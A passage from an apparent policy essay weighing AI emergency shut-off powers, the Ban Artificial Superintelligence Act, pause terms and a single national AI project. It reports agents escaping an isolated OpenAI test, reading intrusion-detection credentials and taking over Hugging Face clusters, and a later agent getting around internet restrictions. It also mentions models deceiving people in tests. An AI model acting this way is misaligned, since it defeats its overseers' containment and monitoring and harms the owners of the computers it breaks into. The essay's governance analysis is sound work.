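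Less drastic measures had already failed in July, when OpenAI's isolation of the test did not hold and its monitoring did not reveal the attack in time. An intrusion in progress also resembles Floyd's incoming missile, since no licensing scheme could stop it that day. Officials could still start with a milder step, telephoning the company, and issue an order only if it refused or did not answer.

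The planners' best argument is speed. In Willison's timeline, the agents gained administrator control over several Hugging Face clusters in under 13 hours. A more capable system might copy itself to outside computers in that time, and nobody could recall the copies. A court hearing might start too late, and a company might hesitate to stop a system it had spent a fortune on.

The sceptics' best reply is that private defenders stopped this attack, while the government would have been among the last to learn of it. Like Cato, they also worry that officials could use such a power to punish companies they dislike.

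A narrow statute could answer much of the objection. It could let a duty officer at one named agency issue an order only when logs showed an AI system running commands on computers without their owner's permission. The order would have to name the system, and the developer would carry it out. It would lapse after 72 hours unless a judge extended it, and the agency would gain no other powers. The government would publish its reasons afterward and compensate the developer if the order had been unjustified. The objective trigger comes from Frazier, the compensation from Hayek and the later court review from California's proposal. The 72 hours are only an example, and a longer period might be necessary if copies of the system had spread.

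Mistakes would usually do little harm before they were corrected. The model behind the July attack was internal, so suspending it for three days would have inconvenienced mainly OpenAI's researchers. Suspending a public model that hospitals or banks relied on would be more disruptive, so the officer should have to consider whether cutting off one misbehaving group of agents would be enough.

With limits like these, the power passes the tests. It could rightly override deliberation for a few days, because people can't usefully debate an intrusion while it spreads but can debate it properly the following week.

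### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives the bill's two definitions of superintelligence. One covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The other covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, which the sponsors' press release says includes overthrowing the federal government. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader and included systems that merely match people across a wide range of domains, as well as systems that someone could easily modify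 to do so.

The later wording is narrower but still hard to apply. Current models outperform most people on many written tests but fail at some simple jobs, so whether a system is better in "most domains" depends on how someone divides human abilities into domains. Under the other definition, inspectors have to predict whether a system could disempower humanity, because they can't safely let it try.

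Casar also emphasized a ban on systems with what Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics." These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. Researchers have already caught models deceiving people in tests, so a literal reading might outlaw products that millions of people use, although Casar said the bill would not pause all AI. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the regulator to watch, a much milder approach than a ban. Congress would need to make clear whether it meant a ban or a warning sign, especially since violations could lead to prison sentences.

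The pause has a more precise boundary. It would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. If 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips each performed about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, they would reach that total in

10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about a month. Inspectors can check a figure like this, but it would become outdated. If better methods halved the necessary computation every year, developers could train an equally capable model two years later with 2.5 × 10^24 operations and stay outside the pause. The ban on dangerous capabilities might still catch that model.

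The pause would begin at once and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. The company would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a model to the public. A board of scientific and technical advisers would support the department.

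The bill's penalties are severe. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, some company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could forfeit intellectual property and other assets. A company could also face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. The sponsors compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The recklessness requirement protects people who take reasonable care, but it would protect researchers better if they could tell in advance which systems were illegal.

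### Who would end the pause?

The bill sets a condition for ending the pause but no date, and the executive branch would do most of the work of meeting that condition. A president who liked the pause could leave posts empty, while one who disliked it could quickly fill them with people who would write weak rules. Trump would probably do the latter, since Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes him telling the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence."

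Even a well-meaning administration might need years to get a Department of Artificial Intelligence working. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. The new department would have to hire scarce specialists and write rules for a technology that changes much faster than mortgages do.

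In March Sanders also introduced a bill that would end a moratorium differently. It would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress enacted protections against the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). That would leave the decision with legislators, but a minority able to block the new law could keep the moratorium going indefinitely. A fixed term would be better than either arrangement. If the pause lapsed after 18 months unless Congress voted to renew it, neither an empty department nor a minority in Congress could prolong it.

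### A drastic law need not be an emergency measure

The Act would be drastic, but passing it, like holding the vote Sanders asked for in December, would break none of Congress's own rules. Courts could still review it and a later Congress could repeal it, as with any ordinary law, so the ban would be "permanent" only in that it had no expiry date.

Floyd's requirement that governments try milder alternatives before they have a duty to securitize therefore does not apply directly. Legislators often start with a strict rule, such as requiring companies to prove that a drug works before selling it. They must give the public good reasons and give the people they regulate a fair hearing, but they do not have to show that every weaker law has failed.

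However, some of the department's powers would resemble emergency powers. Tom's Guide reports that the department could order companies to disconnect dangerous systems from the internet, modify them or disable them. Congress should put the same limits on those orders as on a separate cut-off power, because an order could be unfair even if a legislature passed the law that authorized it.

### What governments and companies have tried

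Whether milder measures have failed still matters for judging how urgent the Act is, and it matters much more for anyone who wants to bypass Congress.

AI companies have paused some of their own work. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause training and tool use for its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Anthropic also suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks over the summer. Sanders's office claimed in early September that no company had taken meaningful steps to honor its promises to pause, according to MeriTalk. That was too harsh, though two weeks is a short time to make a system safe.

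The federal government has relied on voluntary measures. In June President Trump created an optional process for companies to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September he and six companies signed the White House Accord, which promises internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force.

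Binding measures exist elsewhere. Since August the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Illinois has adopted a law on audits of AI developers.

Congress also has milder options than a ban. Senate bill S. 2938 would require companies to join a federal testing program before deploying an advanced system. According to Congress Docket, violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. LegisTrack reports that the program would last seven years unless renewed. Congress has not passed the bill. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up work on AI oversight bills.

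| Measure | Who can enforce it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | The company itself | Tried; another OpenAI agent evaded its limits within a month of the August restart |
| Federal model sharing | Nobody | Voluntary since June |
| White House Accord | Nobody | Signed in September |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | European Commission | Enforceable for four months |
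| Illinois audit law | State authorities | New |
| Federal testing under S. 2938 | Department of Energy | Not enacted |
| Power to block or halt models (Amodei, California officials) | A regulator, with court review in California's plan | Proposed in November |

Voluntary control has been fairly tested in one respect. Three leading companies failed to keep their own systems away from other people's computers, and OpenAI failed again after it had paused and tightened its controls. This counts as a failure of companies supervising themselves without outside help, although OpenAI caught the September agent quickly.

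Binding regulation has barely begun, so nobody can say it has failed. Four months is too short to judge the European rules, and the American testing program doesn't exist. International measures are at an even earlier stage. According to Forkast, all members of the G20, a group of major economies, endorsed principles in early September that advise against creating new AI-specific regulators.

Planners can reply that political refusal is also a kind of failure. If Congress never passes a licensing law, a rule that someone must try licensing first could block stronger action forever. They have a point about private citizens and other countries, who can't make Congress act. But a president who has opposed regulation can hardly use its absence to justify giving himself emergency powers, because he would be creating the necessity he relied on.

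### Is the pause justified?

Sanders argues that someone racing toward a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. The planners' best argument is that a pause keeps other choices open, because companies can train a delayed model later but nobody can take back a superintelligence that has escaped. A pause could also lower the yearly danger while people deliberate. Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, which could otherwise shorten the time available for every later decision.

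Some people who build these systems agree. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). His opinion deserves attention because he works in the industry, but it is still an opinion. Sanders goes beyond the evidence when he says in the press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, that scientists "have been clear" that AI is an existential threat. Many scientists have said so, but others disagree.

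Sceptics reply that waiting also harms people. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington, warns that a ban would sacrifice faster medical research, higher productivity and lower costs for families. If a pause delayed a cure by two years, repealing it later would not help the patients who had died in the meantime.

Opponents' more difficult objection concerns China. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, but the American pause would take effect without them. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home without a deal abroad. A rival could catch up during the pause, and repealing the law would not restore the lead. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that lawmakers in Britain have also sought a ban, but this only slightly eases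 the concern, because most opponents worry about China.

The strength of this objection depends on how far ahead the United States is. In September Trump said it was leading China "by a lot." If he was right, the country could pause briefly without losing its lead, which would weaken the usual case against a pause, but an open-ended pause might outlast any lead. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

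On present evidence, a pause is defensible only if it has a fixed end. The attacks of 2026 show that companies could not reliably contain the systems they already had, which is a good reason to delay much stronger ones while inspectors get ready, but they do not show how long the delay should be. The permanent ban is easier to defend in principle than the pause, because it targets a system that could be impossible to correct and allows less capable ones. But it needs definitions that an engineer could apply before building anything. If Congress passed such a law after a real debate, opponents could reasonably call it a mistake, but not a seizure of power.

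### A single project to build superintelligence

The most far-reaching measure would give one national or international project the sole right to build superintelligence. Keeping everyone else from building it would take nearly everything a ban would require, including inspectors, limits on computing and penalties for violators. The measure would also add the danger of building the system.

S. 2938 comes closer to this idea than the Sanders bill does. LegisTrack describes it as raising the possibility of national-level intervention if AI approaches or exceeds superintelligence. But the bill would only provide for gathering evidence and having Congress consider options, which is a sensible way to prepare and does not create a monopoly.

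The case for a single project needs evidence that uncontrolled competition is dangerous enough to forbid and that the project could control what it builds. The July attack gives some support to the first claim and counts against the second. OpenAI described its test environment as highly isolated, yet the agents escaped through a flaw nobody knew about and read credentials for the intrusion-detection tool. A government site might have better guards and less commercial pressure, but it would contain a much more capable system, and its software would also have unknown flaws.

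Secrecy would make those flaws harder to notice. OpenAI learned the full extent of its failure only because it talked to Hugging Face, an independent victim that had publicly disclosed the attack. If a secret state project's agents broke into a contractor's computers, officials might classify the incident and forbid the contractor to mention it.

The planners' best precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Congress gave a civilian commission a monopoly on producing and owning the material for atomic bombs, and in 1954 it loosened the monopoly to let private companies run reactors under license. Congress therefore created an exclusive project through an ordinary statute that later legislators could change.

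The precedent is limited because the commission's bombs could not replace the people who might refuse an order, as Davidson and colleagues fear advanced AI could. Congress therefore never had to worry that officials would ignore a vote to end the project. The government that declared the need for an AI project would also gain the most from it, which Hayek's separation of powers would forbid.

An international project would reduce that danger and the incentive for a national race, but the host country could seize it. The American group that proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946 wanted to spread the plants among countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would gain no decisive advantage. Spreading AI sites would not give the same protection, because a trained model is a set of files and one stolen copy may be enough to give that advantage. Members with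 a right to withdraw could also take what they had learned and start the race again, but without that right they would have no way out of a project that went wrong.

The international version also conflicts with the urgency that is supposed to justify it. Rival governments would need to agree on money, staff, inspections and control of the finished system. If they have time for that, they have time to try licensing or a verified ban first. Otherwise, only a national project could be ready soon enough, and it would carry greater risks of racing and entrenchment.

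Supporters of an exclusive project have to show that it is better than the other available measures, most of which nobody has yet tried. A planner might reply that the project should be compared with the present race, not with an ideal world. Suppose, for illustration, that the race had a 30 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the project had a 15 percent chance, counting both loss of control and permanent tyranny, and a ban that both the United States and China could verify had a 10 percent chance of failing catastrophically. The project would look like a great improvement on the race, but it would still be the wrong choice because the ban would be safer.

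The single project therefore fails the tests for now. Its mistakes would be the hardest to correct, because governments could close a laboratory but might not be able to shut down what it had built. The case for the project would be stronger if researchers could show hostile outside examiners that they can control increasingly capable systems, and if a serious attempt at a verified ban had failed. Even then, several governments would need separate, tested ways to stop the project before it began training a system that could prevent them from doing so.
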